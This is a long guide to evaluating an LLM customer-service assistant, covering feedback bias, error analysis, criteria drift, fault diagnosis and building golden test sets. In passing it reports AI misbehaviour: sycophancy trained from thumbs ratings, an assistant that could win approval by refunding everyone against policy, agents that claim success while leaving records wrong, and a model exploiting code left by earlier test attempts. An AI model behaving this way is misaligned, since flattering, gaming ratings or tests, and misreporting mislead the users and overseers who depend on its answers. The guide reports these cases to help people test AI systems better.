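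A small random sample can be more useful than many volunteers. The shop could pick 200 conversations at random, ask those customers directly and offer a voucher to anyone who doesn't reply. If 60% eventually answer, the first factor in the bias formula drops from nearly 1 to 0.4. The sample would also include some customers who would never have clicked a button.

### When customers like a wrong answer

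The kettle customer disliked a wrong answer, so her thumbs-down pointed to a real failure. Approval and correctness can also come apart:

| | Customer pleased | Customer displeased |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | Faulty kettle, day 41: the assistant issues a refund | Unwanted toaster, day 41: the assistant refuses a refund |
| Wrong answer | The assistant promises a refund but never issues it | Faulty kettle, day 41: the assistant refuses a refund |

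Suppose half of the shop's 90 rejected replies in a week are wrong, and so are 10% of the 210 that customers approved. That makes 45 wrong replies with a thumbs-down and 21 with a thumbs-up. A team that reads only the rejected replies would miss about a third of the errors among the rated replies.

Customers often rate how the company treated them. In Hong and Potteiger's study, a customer whose order had arrived incomplete gave 5 out of 5 to a chat that recorded the problem without solving it. Another customer asked where to buy a product, received more guidance instead, and gave a 1. Some ratings mean nothing. One customer called the assistant "very helpful", gave it a 1, and explained that they had just wanted to press something.

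Users may also praise a model for doing something it shouldn't, as when a customer at the shop is delighted with a refund that the policy doesn't allow. Liu and colleagues automatically scored the toxicity of users' messages in the conversation collections from the previous section. Messages whose replies earned praise scored slightly higher than random ones. When the researchers read examples, they found people praising the model for going along with improper requests. In the LMSYS collection, many were trying to "jailbreak" the model, or talk it out of its safety rules, and used praise as encouragement. In WildChat, praise more often followed concrete, demanding requests, perhaps because the model had handled them well. What praise means therefore depends on who is using the product and why.

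A much larger study found a similar problem in conversations about people's lives. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They used another Claude model to classify the conversations for three risks, which they call "disempowerment potential": that the conversation could leave someone with false beliefs, that the user was handing moral judgements to the model, or that the user was letting it make decisions that should rest on the user's own values. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three received a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation.

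In some of these conversations, the user appeared to have acted on the advice, for example by sending a partner a message that Claude had drafted. The share of thumbs-up in these cases was well below average, which is unsurprising because the researchers identified many of them by the regret that users expressed. But when users had apparently come to believe something false, they still gave an above-average share of thumbs-up. A rating can reflect only what the user knows at the time, and misled users usually don't know they have been misled.

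The study doesn't establish that users prefer such replies to better ones, because each rating applied to a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer. Severe cases are also rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations. Even so, if users had noticed and disliked these replies, they would probably have rated the conversations below average.

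Customers may also rate an answer before they can tell whether it was true. A shop customer who reads "your refund is on its way" may click thumbs-up, then discover two weeks later that no money has arrived. The shop can catch this by checking each promise that got a thumbs-up against the order record, or by asking the customer again after the refund should have arrived.

### One person's taste or everyone's problem

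Complaints also mix personal tastes with errors that other customers will encounter. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to separate the two, and it classified about half of the real comments as relevant to everyone. A human annotator reviewed 165 of the model's decisions and judged 86% correct and 7% wrong; the rest were outside the annotator's expertise. That is accurate enough for a first sorting, but a team should still read the comments that the model sets aside.

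Counting complaints is a poor way to tell the two apart. The kettle error affects only customers whose goods turn out to be faulty between the 31st and the 90th day, so few people will complain about it, even though every one of those customers may get the wrong answer. An isolated complaint may also come from a fault that few people have encountered, as with Anthropic's server bugs of 2025.

A preference can also justify a change if enough people share it. If a third of customers ask for shorter replies, the default length is probably wrong, even if no reply is incorrect. The shop should count customers rather than messages, because one person can send ten. As a similar precaution, SAP's model summarizes a topic only if at least four comments mention it, and it has to list the comments behind each summary so that staff can check them.

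### Does feedback help to repair answers?

Researchers disagree about how useful extracted follow-up messages are. Liu and colleagues took 1,000 exchanges from each collection in which a user had given negative feedback, and had GPT-4o-mini write two new replies for each exchange. It wrote one from the original request alone and the other from the request, the rejected reply and the user's complaint. A reward model, which is trained to predict which replies people prefer, then compared the two. On LMSYS, the reply written with the complaint won 48% of the time when the reward model was also given the complaint, but only 19% when it wasn't.

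Liu and colleagues also trained two small models on 20,000 rewritten replies at a time, and the results depended on the test. With data from WildChat, training on rewrites that used the complaints raised the score of one model, Vicuna-7B, from 6.09 to 6.86 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly short questions. On WildBench, which has longer and more complex tasks, the same training lowered its score from 26.0 to 23.4. Training on rewrites of randomly chosen replies, made without any feedback, raised the WildBench score from 26.0 to 28.7. The researchers suggest that WildBench's requests are already clear, and that a model trained to guess at unstated wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

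Their comparison puts feedback at a disadvantage. The 19% comes from a scorer that saw the original request but not the user's later complaint. If the user first asked for a pasta recipe and then said it should be vegan, the vegan recipe may well look worse to that scorer. The model that used the complaint had also seen the rejected reply, which may have led it to repeat some of that reply's weaknesses. Their classifier also often mistook ordinary messages for feedback, so some of the "complaints" in the training data probably weren't complaints.

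Don-Yehiya and colleagues designed a cleaner comparison. Both of their revisions started from the rejected reply, and only one had the feedback. They removed complaints that seemed to be a matter of taste and used a stronger model as a judge in two separate tasks. For the first, it saw the feedback and decided whether each revision had dealt with it. For the second, it saw the conversation and both revisions but not the feedback, and picked the better one. On the real conversations, as the previous section reported, feedback raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller. The most informative cases are those in which, according to the first task, only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem:

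| | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that only the feedback version fixed | 215 | 274 |
| Judge picked the fixed version | 34% | 54% |
| Judge picked the unfixed version | 63% | 41% |

They conclude that feedback is useful but that LLM judges' scores don't reflect the improvement. If so, Liu and colleagues may have found feedback unhelpful partly because their automatic scorer had the same flaw.

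The real conversations can't settle this. All these figures depend on the judge's decisions about which problems were fixed, and a human annotator who checked 63 of those decisions agreed poorly with the judge (kappa 0.24). Many of the 215 and 274 cases may not be real repairs, and the judge may sometimes have been right to pick the other version. The first task also favours revisions written with feedback, because it asks whether they did what the feedback requested. If the owner of the unwanted toaster wrongly insists that she has 90 days, a revision that gives her a refund deals with her complaint but breaks the shop's policy.

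The experiments with planted errors are stronger evidence, because the researchers knew what needed fixing and the human check agreed well with the judge (a kappa of 0.81). Even just saying that the reply was wrong raised the repair rate by roughly 3 to 10 percentage points. The judge was less reliable at comparing revisions, however. It picked the original reply over a copy with a planted error at least 96% of the time, but when only one of the larger model's two revisions had fixed the error, it picked that one just 55% of the time. The revisions written without feedback contained more changes of style, which seem to have skewed its choices. The planted-error test is also easier than real use, because the feedback came from the model that had planted the error and usually explained exactly how to fix it.

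A specific, correct complaint helps a model repair the reply it refers to, but training a model on thousands of unchecked complaints is much less certain to improve it. A team that changes its product in response to a complaint should also ask a judge specific questions about the new reply, not just which reply is better. In the kettle test case, the judge checks whether the refund went through and whether the reply applied the 30-day limit, so a more polished refusal can't pass. The judge's answers still need to be checked against people's, which a later section covers.

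### Pointer, trend and target

Feedback is most useful for finding failures. When a reply gets a thumbs-down or a correction, the shop's staff can open its trace and compare the reply with the policy and the order record. They should also read some approved replies and a random sample of unrated conversations. The 90 rejected replies a week are candidates for the golden set, but their number is a poor measure of how often the assistant fails.

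Biased feedback can still be useful for tracking trends, because a constant bias cancels out when the shop compares one month with the next. But the bias often changes. Suppose the shop moves the thumbs buttons, and the share of its ratings about refunds rises from 15% to 30% while the share about delivery falls from 60% to 45%. Even if customers are as happy as before within each topic, the overall share of thumbs-up drops from 70% to 64%. The weighted figure stays at 62%, so the shop should track that figure and note every change to the buttons or the survey.

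Improving the product can also change who responds. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with disempowerment potential became more common among rated conversations during 2025, but they couldn't tell why. As the models improved, users may have had fewer basic failures to report, so other kinds of conversation made up a larger share of those rated. A trend in ratings is a reason to investigate, but it shouldn't decide a release by itself. The same caution applies when ratings and test scores disagree. Rudd and colleagues take high test scores with low satisfaction as a sign that the test set doesn't represent real use. That is worth checking first, but customers may also give low ratings because they dislike a company policy, such as the one on returns.

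Feedback is most dangerous when developers use it as a target. The shop's assistant could raise its share of thumbs-up ratings by refunding everyone, including the toaster's owner. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues trained Vicuna-7B towards replies that users had praised and away from those they had criticised, which lowered its WildBench score from 26.0 to 21.3. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a flattering version of GPT-4o after adding users' thumbs ratings to its training signals.

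Broader criteria reduce the danger but may not remove it. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a kind of reward model, that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They gave Claude 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers, generated 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to select among them. The selected replies were disempowering about as often as the replies overall. If the shop's managers want a number to aim for, they should use the share of refund requests that are resolved according to policy. They can also track the thumbs ratings, and someone should read the conversations if the two measures move in opposite directions.

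## Reading conversations and counting failures

The shop's staff still have to read conversations themselves, but they can read only a small share of the 10,000 a week. Feedback can help them choose which ones. *AI Evals*, a hamel.dev guide by two people who teach the subject to engineers, calls error analysis the most important activity in evaluation. They report spending 60–80% of development time on error analysis and evaluation in their own projects.

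### From notes to failure types

Suppose the shop draws 100 of last week's conversations at random. It adds 60 that are more likely to contain trouble: 20 that led to a thumbs-down or a complaint, the 20 longest, and 20 chosen at random from those in which a tool returned an error. The random sample shows how common each failure is, and the targeted sample helps the staff find failures too rare to turn up in 100 conversations. Every way of targeting misses something. Customers don't complain about errors they haven't noticed, and a conversation may be long only because the customer bought six things. hamel.dev therefore recommends keeping some random traces in every batch.

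A reader goes through each trace and writes a short note in her own words about the first thing that went wrong for the customer. For the kettle, she might write "applied the 30-day limit to a faulty item". The second refusal followed from that mistake, so she doesn't note it separately. Recording only the first failure saves time, but it undercounts failures that tend to come late in a conversation, and these may seem to increase once the team has fixed the earlier ones.

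The notes should cover anything that makes the product worse, even if the model didn't cause it. For example, an assistant might tell a customer that her order has shipped but give no tracking link, because nobody has built a way to fetch one. The reader doesn't try to explain the failures yet, because diagnosis is slow and the team may decide not to fix some of them.

After a few dozen traces, she sorts the notes into failure types. A language model can suggest groups, but it may combine problems that need different fixes, such as a crash after login and a slow login. The advice on hamel.dev is to read at least 30 traces before seeing a model's suggestions, because the suggestions can bias the reader. After that, the model can search for similar failures while she accepts or rejects what it finds. Researchers did the whole job by hand for *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025),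 reading 900 traces without preset categories. When they noticed a new pattern, they checked for it in the traces they had already read.

The reader can stop when new traces add no new failure types and don't change the existing ones. Qualitative researchers call this theoretical saturation, which is unrelated to the saturation of a test. hamel.dev suggests reading at least 100 traces and repeating the exercise every two to four weeks. Rare failures can still remain, because a failure that affects 1% of conversations has only a 26% chance of appearing in the next 30.

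Reading can also mislead when the reader has to guess what the user wanted. *MonitrLLM* (2026), a study of students' conversations with language models, counted a failure only if the student's own note or rating indicated an unmet goal. This avoids guesswork but leaves out errors the student never noticed. The shop's reader can check the order record and the returns policy, so she doesn't have to rely on the customer's opinion.

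### What the counts can show

The shop's results might look like this:

| First failure in the conversation | 100 random | 60 targeted | Likely share of all conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cites the wrong refund policy | 12 | 19 | 7% to 20% |
| Asks for something the customer has already said | 7 | 8 | 3% to 14% |
| Doesn't pass the customer to staff when it should | 4 | 6 | 2% to 10% |
| Promises a refund that it never issues | 0 | 3 | Up to about 3% |

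The last column uses only the random sample. For the first three rows, it gives a 95% interval from a standard formula (the Wilson interval), where p is the share in the sample, n is the number of conversations and z is 1.96:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.12 and n = 100, this gives about 7% to 20%, or 700 to 2,000 conversations a week. Reading 400 conversations and finding 48 failures would narrow the range to about 9% to 16%, so four times the reading roughly halves the uncertainty. The first 100 conversations may be enough for the shop to see that refund policy deserves attention, but it can't be sure from them that the first failure is more common than the second.

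For a failure that appears in none of the 100, the shop can ask how common it could be and still escape notice 5% of the time:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3%

Up to 300 customers a week could therefore be waiting for refunds that will never come. The three cases in the targeted sample show that the problem exists. It may deserve attention before the repeated questions, because a false promise about money does more harm.

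The targeted counts don't show how common each failure is, because the shop chose those conversations for signs of trouble. Suppose 1,200 of the week's conversations cite the wrong policy. If 3% of those customers click thumbs-down and 0.6% of the others do, the shop gets 36 thumbs-down conversations with the failure and about 53 without it. Someone who read only those would find the failure in 40% of them, although it occurs in 12% of all conversations. False promises would be under-represented, because customers don't discover them until later. The combined result from both samples, 31 of 160 or 19%, doesn't estimate the rate for any real group of customers.

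A targeted sample can give a failure rate for the group it came from if the shop drew it at random within that group. If 12 of the 20 sampled conversations with tool errors contain a failure, the rate among all conversations with tool errors is probably between 39% and 78%. hamel.dev recommends reading 100 "diverse" traces, which a model selects from groups of similar conversations. These cover more kinds of request than a random sample of the same size, but they over-represent unusual requests, so their failure rate may not match the rate across all conversations.

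### How standards change during reading

A reader's criteria for failure tend to change as she reads. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues named this *criteria drift* in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They watched nine practitioners use EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria and graders and compares the graders' verdicts with the user's. The researchers provided a task in which a model had to pick out up to three well-known names from each of 100 tweets.

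Some participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and others reinterpreted the criteria they had. Two of them at first failed any response that listed something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more responses they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. Another noticed that the model sometimes turned "#Nike" into "Nike" and wasn't sure whether a rule against hashtags covered this, saying, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

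Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully determine the criteria before judging outputs. They doubt that more time would settle the criteria, because people adapted them to the outputs they saw. The study was small, and most participants spent no more than 40 minutes on a task that wasn't their own. The hamel.dev guide reports the same phenomenon, but Shankar helped write it, so it isn't independent support. *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (2026) describes something similar on a larger scale. After a model had labelled a large collection of texts, the researchers studied its errors, then tightened their own rules and corrected some of the human labels they had treated as the right answers.

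Revised criteria aren't always better. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises the possibility that people are partly reacting to the particular outputs they saw. After seeing outputs, its participants were more inclined to add criteria about formatting and readability, while some of their earlier themes became less prominent. A reader at the shop who realises how tiresome it is to repeat an order number has learned something about customers, but if she starts to accept the wrong refund rule because the assistant cites it so often, she has lowered the standard.

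So the shop should write down in advance the rules that don't depend on what the assistant does, such as the 30-day and 90-day limits. It can leave the finer criteria until after the first reading. If the reader changes a definition partway through, for example by deciding at conversation 60 that repeated questions count as failures, she has to check the first 59 again, or the total of seven will be too low. One of the nine practitioners twice gave a bad grade just to be consistent with earlier ones, so the grades no longer honestly reflected that person's judgement.

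### Who should read

hamel.dev recommends that most small and medium-sized companies put one domain expert in charge, a "benevolent dictator" who listens to others but makes the final decision. This gives the company one standard and avoids long arguments over individual conversations. At the shop, the expert would probably be an experienced support agent who knows the returns policy and can tell when a customer is about to give up. Engineers can help at the start, because they notice broken tools and bad searches. Hiring an outside firm is usually a mistake, since the people who have to improve the product would learn little from the reading.

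But qualified people can hold different standards, and a single reader will show only one of them. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health. They used the same rubric, but their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.40 is a common minimum. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. In interviews, each described a coherent approach: one put safety first, one focused on keeping the person engaged, and one gave more weight to culture. A company that hired only one of them would have received consistent labels without learning that the others disagreed. Averaging all three psychiatrists' ratings might have produced a standard that none of them held.

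Experts sometimes agree more closely. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians rated how chatbots handled suicide risk, with agreement of about 0.77. These clinicians chose among a few defined categories, such as "best practice" and "high potential for harm", while the psychiatrists scored eight broader factors on five-point scales. More specific questions may explain part of the difference in agreement, though the two studies also used different material.

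Experts can also miss what ordinary users notice. According to *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, lay users pay more attention to clarity, format and tone and less to technical correctness. One practitioner told van der Maden and colleagues that a young Black woman had found a chatbot patronising, which had not occurred to the team. One knowledgeable reader is enough to judge answers about the shop's refund rules, because the written policy settles most disputes. For tone, or for when to pass an upset customer to a person, a second reader should judge about 30 of the same conversations before the two compare their judgements.

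### Why teams can't act on their results

Van der Maden and colleagues carried out their 19 interviews between February and May 2025 and presented the study at CHI 2026, a conference on human-computer interaction. The practitioners' organisations ranged from fewer than five people to more than 500, and the products included in-car voice assistants, a tool for legal documents and software that writes up medical consultations. Most used models that other companies had built. The researchers identified ten practices:

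| Practice | Practitioners, out of 19 |
|---|---|
| Informal first tests, or "vibe checks" | 12 |
| Collecting feedback from users | 17 |
| Working with domain experts | 15 |
| Running automated tests | 13 |
| Turning broad goals into specific qualities to test | 14 |
| Choosing practical metrics | 14 |
| Turning one-off methods into reusable ones | 11 |
| Agreeing with colleagues on what to evaluate | 13 |
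| Documenting and sharing methods | 6 |
| Making the case for evaluation inside the company | 10 |

Only three of the 19 practitioners used LLM judges, which have probably become more common since. Ten had trouble agreeing on the purpose of an evaluation, 13 had trouble defining what "good" meant, 13 had trouble choosing a method, and 10 had technical or staffing problems. The most common difficulty, which affected 17, was turning results into improvements, which the researchers call the *results-actionability gap*.

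Some results were too vague to act on. The team whose chatbot seemed patronising couldn't tell whether to change its tone, the length of its replies or the whole interaction. Other results were precise but didn't show the cause. One practitioner described how hard it is to improve a product that scores 4.6 out of ten when the prompt, the search and the model could all be responsible. Some teams found it easier to start again.

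In other cases, nobody had decided what a bad result would mean. One practitioner asked developers what they would do about a score of 0.5 for groundedness, which measures how well the retrieved documents support an answer. The developers offered to "monitor for trends", but nobody would say whether a bad score could lead them to withdraw the product. Better diagnosis wouldn't have solved this, because the team needed to agree on a threshold and a response before it saw the score.

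Van der Maden and colleagues recommend planning evaluation while designing the product, recording what the team observes and changes, and changing one thing at a time. For each component, they suggest writing down its most likely failure, how the team would notice it and what the team could adjust. The study drew these ideas from teams that seemed to be coping well but didn't test whether the ideas work. It also relied on practitioners' own accounts and recruited participants partly through professional networks. The figure of 17 out of 19 therefore shows that the problem occurs in very different companies, but it isn't an estimate of how common the problem is across the industry.

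### Locating the fault in one conversation

In the kettle trace, the search seems to have been at fault, because it found the page on unwanted goods. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *DoVer* that a cause inferred from a log is only a hypothesis until someone tests it. They reviewed 29 failures in which other researchers had labelled the step responsible, and found 14 of the labels uncertain.

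To test the hypothesis, the shop can replay the conversation in a copy of the system, with a stand-in for the refund tool so that no money moves. It changes one component, leaves the rest alone and runs the conversation ten times, because the same input can produce different replies. Then it restores that component before changing the next. The results might be:

| Version | Correct refunds in 10 runs |
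|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 1 |
| Page on faulty goods supplied by hand | 9 |
| Instruction added to ask about faults before applying a time limit | 5 |
| Stronger model | 1 |

The unchanged version shows how often the failure disappears by chance. Supplying the right page nearly always fixes it, so a developer should find out why "leaks" didn't bring up that page. Paying for a stronger model wouldn't help. The added instruction also helps, perhaps because it makes the assistant search again. Ma and colleagues likewise found that several different changes could each fix the same failure, so there may not be a single faulty step. The shop can then choose the change that works most reliably and costs least.

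If the right page had made no difference, the shop would have checked the prompt and the model next. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) examines 2,588 failures in which small models had received a passage containing the answer. In at least 61% of each model's failures, the reply had no meaningful overlap with the passage. Larger models should do better, but the test is still worth running because it takes only a few minutes. A correct answer doesn't prove that the search worked. *Sufficient Context* (2024) shows that models sometimes answer correctly when the retrieved text is insufficient, for example by filling the gap with information from their training.

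The shop can repeat the test on all 12 conversations that cite the wrong policy. Perhaps the search failed in nine, the model ignored the right page in two, and the help page was out of date in one. *RAGExplorer* (2026) describes a program that automates this sorting. It checks, in order, whether the search found the necessary evidence, whether that evidence reached the model, and whether the model used it. OpenAI's *Optimizing LLM Accuracy* similarly recommends working out why the answers are wrong before choosing between a new prompt, better retrieval and further training.

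Failures in long conversations are harder to diagnose, so the first step is to simplify the conversation. The shop could ask the assistant in a single message, "My kettle broke after 41 days. Can I get a refund?" If the assistant gets this wrong too, the earlier messages didn't cause the failure.

Some agents search several times, and each search depends on what the last one found. Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026), in *When Failures Propagate*, planted errors at known steps in such searches and let the agent continue. They then tried to locate the errors in the runs that ended with a wrong answer. When they had planted an obvious error, such as an irrelevant document, at the second or third step, an LLM judge that read the trace identified the right step in only 25% to 48% of cases. Repairing one step while holding the others fixed did no better, even though both methods had access to the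 correct answer.

Rerunning everything after the repaired step can point to the wrong step. In a test with subtler errors at the second step, this method found the right step in only 14% of 51 failures, compared with 59% when the other steps stayed fixed. This is probably because repairing the first step and rerunning the rest also replaces the faulty second step, which makes the first step look like the cause. The shop can guard against this by rerunning from the same point without the repair. If the failure disappears anyway, the repair didn't fix it.

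### Are informal checks good enough?

Many teams start more simply, by trying the product, seeing what feels wrong and deciding later what to measure. Van der Maden and colleagues defend this heavy reliance on manual testing, which earlier studies treated as a weakness or a burden. They see it as necessary for products whose quality depends on context and for which familiar metrics often don't show what to change. One practitioner called such checks "irreplaceable". The checks can also be fairly systematic. The designer of a creative-writing assistant ran the same kind of prompt for different characters, asked whether each reply sounded like a real person, and recorded marks out of ten in a huge spreadsheet.

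*From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this view. Of 51 volunteers, mostly technical people recruited through social media, 82% had tested models informally and 86% had come across a model that felt very different from its benchmark scores. The researchers also rewrote programming tasks to suit different kinds of user and had LLM judges choose between two models' answers from that user's point of view. When the judges took a beginner's point of view, one model's share of wins was 3% on the original tasks, 6% on tasks reworded without personalisation and 77% on personalised tasks. The judges were imitating beginners, so this doesn't establish what real beginners prefer, but it suggests that the best model can depend on who is asking and how.

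The same result is a reason not to rely on one developer's impressions, because the developer and the customers may want different things. Developers also tend to try requests that they expect to work, and they rarely repeat the same ones on the next version. If five attempts all succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45%, by the same calculation that gave 3% for 100 conversations. People also overreact to failures. Shankar and colleagues cite research in which users abandoned potentially good prompts after a single bad output. Practitioners value informal checks, but the interviews didn't measure whether the checks led to better products.

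Informal checks are therefore useful for finding failures to look for but a poor basis for approving a release. If a developer spends ten minutes with the shop's assistant and finds it curt, she can add "curt reply" to the list of failure types, and whoever reads the next random sample can count how often it occurs.

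## Building the golden set

Error analysis gives the shop a list of failure types and the traces that show them. Each trace records a single failure by one version of the assistant. To test next month's version on the same request, the staff must turn the trace into a test case that anyone can replay and that states what should have happened.

### From a trace to a test case

First, someone redacts the kettle conversation, keeping the details that determine the right answer. A person should check the result, because hamel.dev warns that redaction tools miss sensitive information. Running the old version on the edited case a few times will show whether it still fails in the same way.

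Besides the conversation, the order record and the date, the case needs a copy of the help pages as they stood that day. The test should run the search again on those pages instead of reusing the page that the search originally returned. If it always supplied the page on unwanted goods, it would keep failing after a developer had fixed the search. A second, smaller case can supply the page on faulty goods and test only what the model does with it. Rudd and colleagues compare such tests of single components to unit tests in ordinary software, because they help isolate the source of a failure.

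Some cases need more than one reply. If the customer hasn't given her order number, the assistant has to ask for it, and something has to answer. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, describe a Microsoft benchmark of 507 business tasks, 98 of them in retail. They define each task by five parts:

x = (b₀, g, T, U, C)

Here b₀ is the initial state of the databases, g is the user's goal, T is the set of tools, U is the set of rules for a language model that plays the user, and C is a list of checks that the agent can't see. The simulated user opens with a fixed request and reveals further facts, such as an order number, only when the agent asks. Every attempt starts from a fresh copy of b₀. Otherwise, in the shop's second run, the agent would find an order that it had already refunded in the first. Anthropic had a similar problem in some internal tests, where Claude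 gained an unfair advantage by looking at the code history left by earlier attempts.

The finished kettle case might look like this:

| Part | Kettle case |
|---|---|
| Input | The conversation up to the order number, with invented personal details |
| Starting state | Delivered 41 days ago, €40 paid, no refund; a copy of that day's help pages |
| Tools | Order lookup, a stand-in for the refund tool, transfer to staff |
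| Must | Refund €40 once and tell the customer |
| Must not | Apply the 30-day limit, promise a refund it hasn't made, or change any other order |
| Reference solution | One refund of €40 and a two-sentence reply |
| Tags | Refund; faulty goods; from a real failure |

The expected behaviour should include only what the assistant could have known. Anthropic gives an example from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. If a task asks for a script without saying where to save it, and the test checks only one location, a capable agent can fail because it saved the script elsewhere. At the shop, a check that the reply mentions a five-day wait for the money is fair only if the wait is mentioned in the help pages or the system prompt.

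The reference solution is a response that passes every check. Someone writes it by hand and runs the graders on it to confirm that the case is solvable and that the graders accept a correct response. If a strong model fails a case on every one of many attempts, Anthropic suspects the case before the model. Its Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. One grader had rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…", and some tasks were ambiguous or impossible to reproduce exactly. After Anthropic fixed these faults and used a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%. The shop should also run the graders on a response that has to fail, and for the kettle case it can use the original refusal.

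Two people who know the returns policy should read the case separately and reach the same verdict on a given response. Suppose one support agent would refund a kettle at once and another would offer a replacement first. If the policy allows both, the test case must count both as correct, or the customer's message must rule one out ("I don't want another one"). If the policy doesn't cover the question, the head of support has to settle it before the case goes into the set. People often notice such gaps only when they try to write the test.

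### Three ways to state what is expected

| Statement | For the kettle | Fits best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | "I've refunded your €40." | Short answers with one right value | Can reject good replies with different wording |
| Required and forbidden properties | Mentions the refund, doesn't apply the 30-day limit | Free text | The list can omit something important |
| Final state | The order record shows one refund of €40 | Actions | Doesn't cover what the customer was told |

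A reference answer works well when the assistant has to pick a category or extract a date, since code can compare the output with the reference, but it works badly for whole paragraphs. Rudd and colleagues illustrate this with summaries of the Apollo 11 mission. One summary repeats most of the reference text but replaces the Moon with Mars. It would score higher on ROUGE, a common measure of word overlap, than a correct summary that says "moon rocks" instead of "lunar samples". For long replies, a reference answer is still useful as an example for human graders or an LLM judge, as long as they don't require a close match.

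A test's reference answer can also be wrong. For *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), experts reviewed one agent's traces on 112 tasks from τ²-bench and found that the official verdict was wrong on 11. In one of these tasks, a customer cancelled two flight reservations and asked what her other upcoming flights cost. The agent made the right changes and gave the right total, $708, but failed the test because its reply didn't contain "1628", a total that included the cancelled flights. The researchers had a reason to look for faults because they propose their own benchmark as a remedy, but anyone can check the total in this example.

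Checking answers against a list of properties avoids the problem of wording. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) suggests pairing each question with facts that the answer must include and checking that nothing in the answer contradicts them. Each property should be a separate yes-or-no item. Under the approach on hamel.dev, an answer with four of five required facts would get four passes and one fail, whereas a general accuracy mark of 4 out of 5 would hide which fact was missing. Forbidden properties need as much thought as required ones, because a reply can mention the €40 refund and still tell the customer that she is too late.

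The final state is the best evidence of whether an agent's action succeeded. Li and colleagues classified failed attempts by 14 models and found that in about 10%, on average, the agent had changed a record but left it in the wrong state, sometimes while reporting success. All 507 of their tasks check the final state, and 30 also check what the agent told the user. The checks also cover unwanted changes, such as a refund on another customer's order.

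Checking the order of the agent's steps is usually a mistake. Anthropic found such tests too rigid because agents regularly find valid routes that nobody anticipated, and Li and colleagues removed tasks whose checks depended on the route. Steps that the policy requires are an exception. If the shop's staff must confirm a customer's identity before refunding her, a refund without that step is a failure even when the final record looks right.

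Most of the shop's cases will combine a final state with a few properties, as the kettle case does.

### Where the cases come from

The shop can take cases from real conversations, ask experts to write them, or generate them with a language model. Real conversations show what customers ask and how they phrase it. Shopify's *Building production ready agentic systems* describes how the company tests Sidekick, an assistant for online merchants. The company stopped using hand-picked examples meant to cover every possible interaction. It now samples real merchant conversations and has at least three product experts label them. Shopify no longer calls these sets "golden", but they fit the definition used here because people have checked them.

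A random sample contains few rare cases, however, and a new product has no conversations to sample. Experts can fill some of these gaps. A support agent at the shop will know about customers who return half of a set, or whose parcel arrived while they were in hospital. Anthropic recommends starting with whatever the team already tries by hand before each release, then going through the bug tracker and the support queue. But experts' time is expensive, and they tend to write clearer questions than customers do.

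Generated test cases are easy to produce, but they can differ from real requests in ways that change a team's decisions. Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, tested the search behind a chatbot for students at Warsaw University of Technology. They had Google's Gemini Notebook write 1,851 questions from the faculty's web pages and documents, and collected 322 real ones by surveying 89 students.

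| | Generated questions | Students' questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 15.7 words | 6.8 words |
| No single page with the answer | 0% | 49% |
| Right page in the top five, fastest search (0.33 seconds) | 82% | 53% |
| Right page in the top five, slowest search (2.7 seconds) | 90% | 53% |

A typical generated question was "What administrative conditions must a student meet to register for the next semester?" Students wrote shorter questions, such as "Session end date?" The slowest search method, which combined matching by meaning with matching by keyword, helped with long questions but not with short ones. A team that relied on the generated questions would have chosen it and made students wait eight times as long for no benefit.

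The difference in size between the two sets doesn't explain the gap. Kucia and Gawlik drew 1,000 random subsets of 165 generated questions, to match the 165 student questions that had an answer page, and the slowest search scored at least 82% on every one. The more worrying result for the search itself is that always returning the five most requested pages would have found the right page for 54.5% of the students' questions, as many as the best of the three searches they tested.

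The students in the study were filling in a survey, so they may have written more tersely than students who need an answer, and the generator ran on its default settings, with no attempt to imitate students. Even so, nearly half of the real questions needed live or personal information or were too vague to match to one page, and a generator that works from existing pages will rarely produce such questions. The shop would not learn from generated questions whether its assistant admits when it doesn't know. Generated tests can also overrate search systems built on language models. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025) reports that this happened often, especially when a model had also labelled the results.

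Generation is most useful for known rules with rare boundary cases. hamel.dev advises against simply asking a model for test questions, which produces repetitive ones. The team should first list the ways in which requests vary and write about 20 combinations by hand. A model can then suggest more combinations and, in a separate step, turn each one into a customer's message. For the shop's returns policy, two reasons and four delivery dates give eight combinations:

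| Reason for return | Day 30 | Day 31 | Day 90 | Day 91 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | Refund | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Faulty | Refund | Refund | Refund | Refuse |

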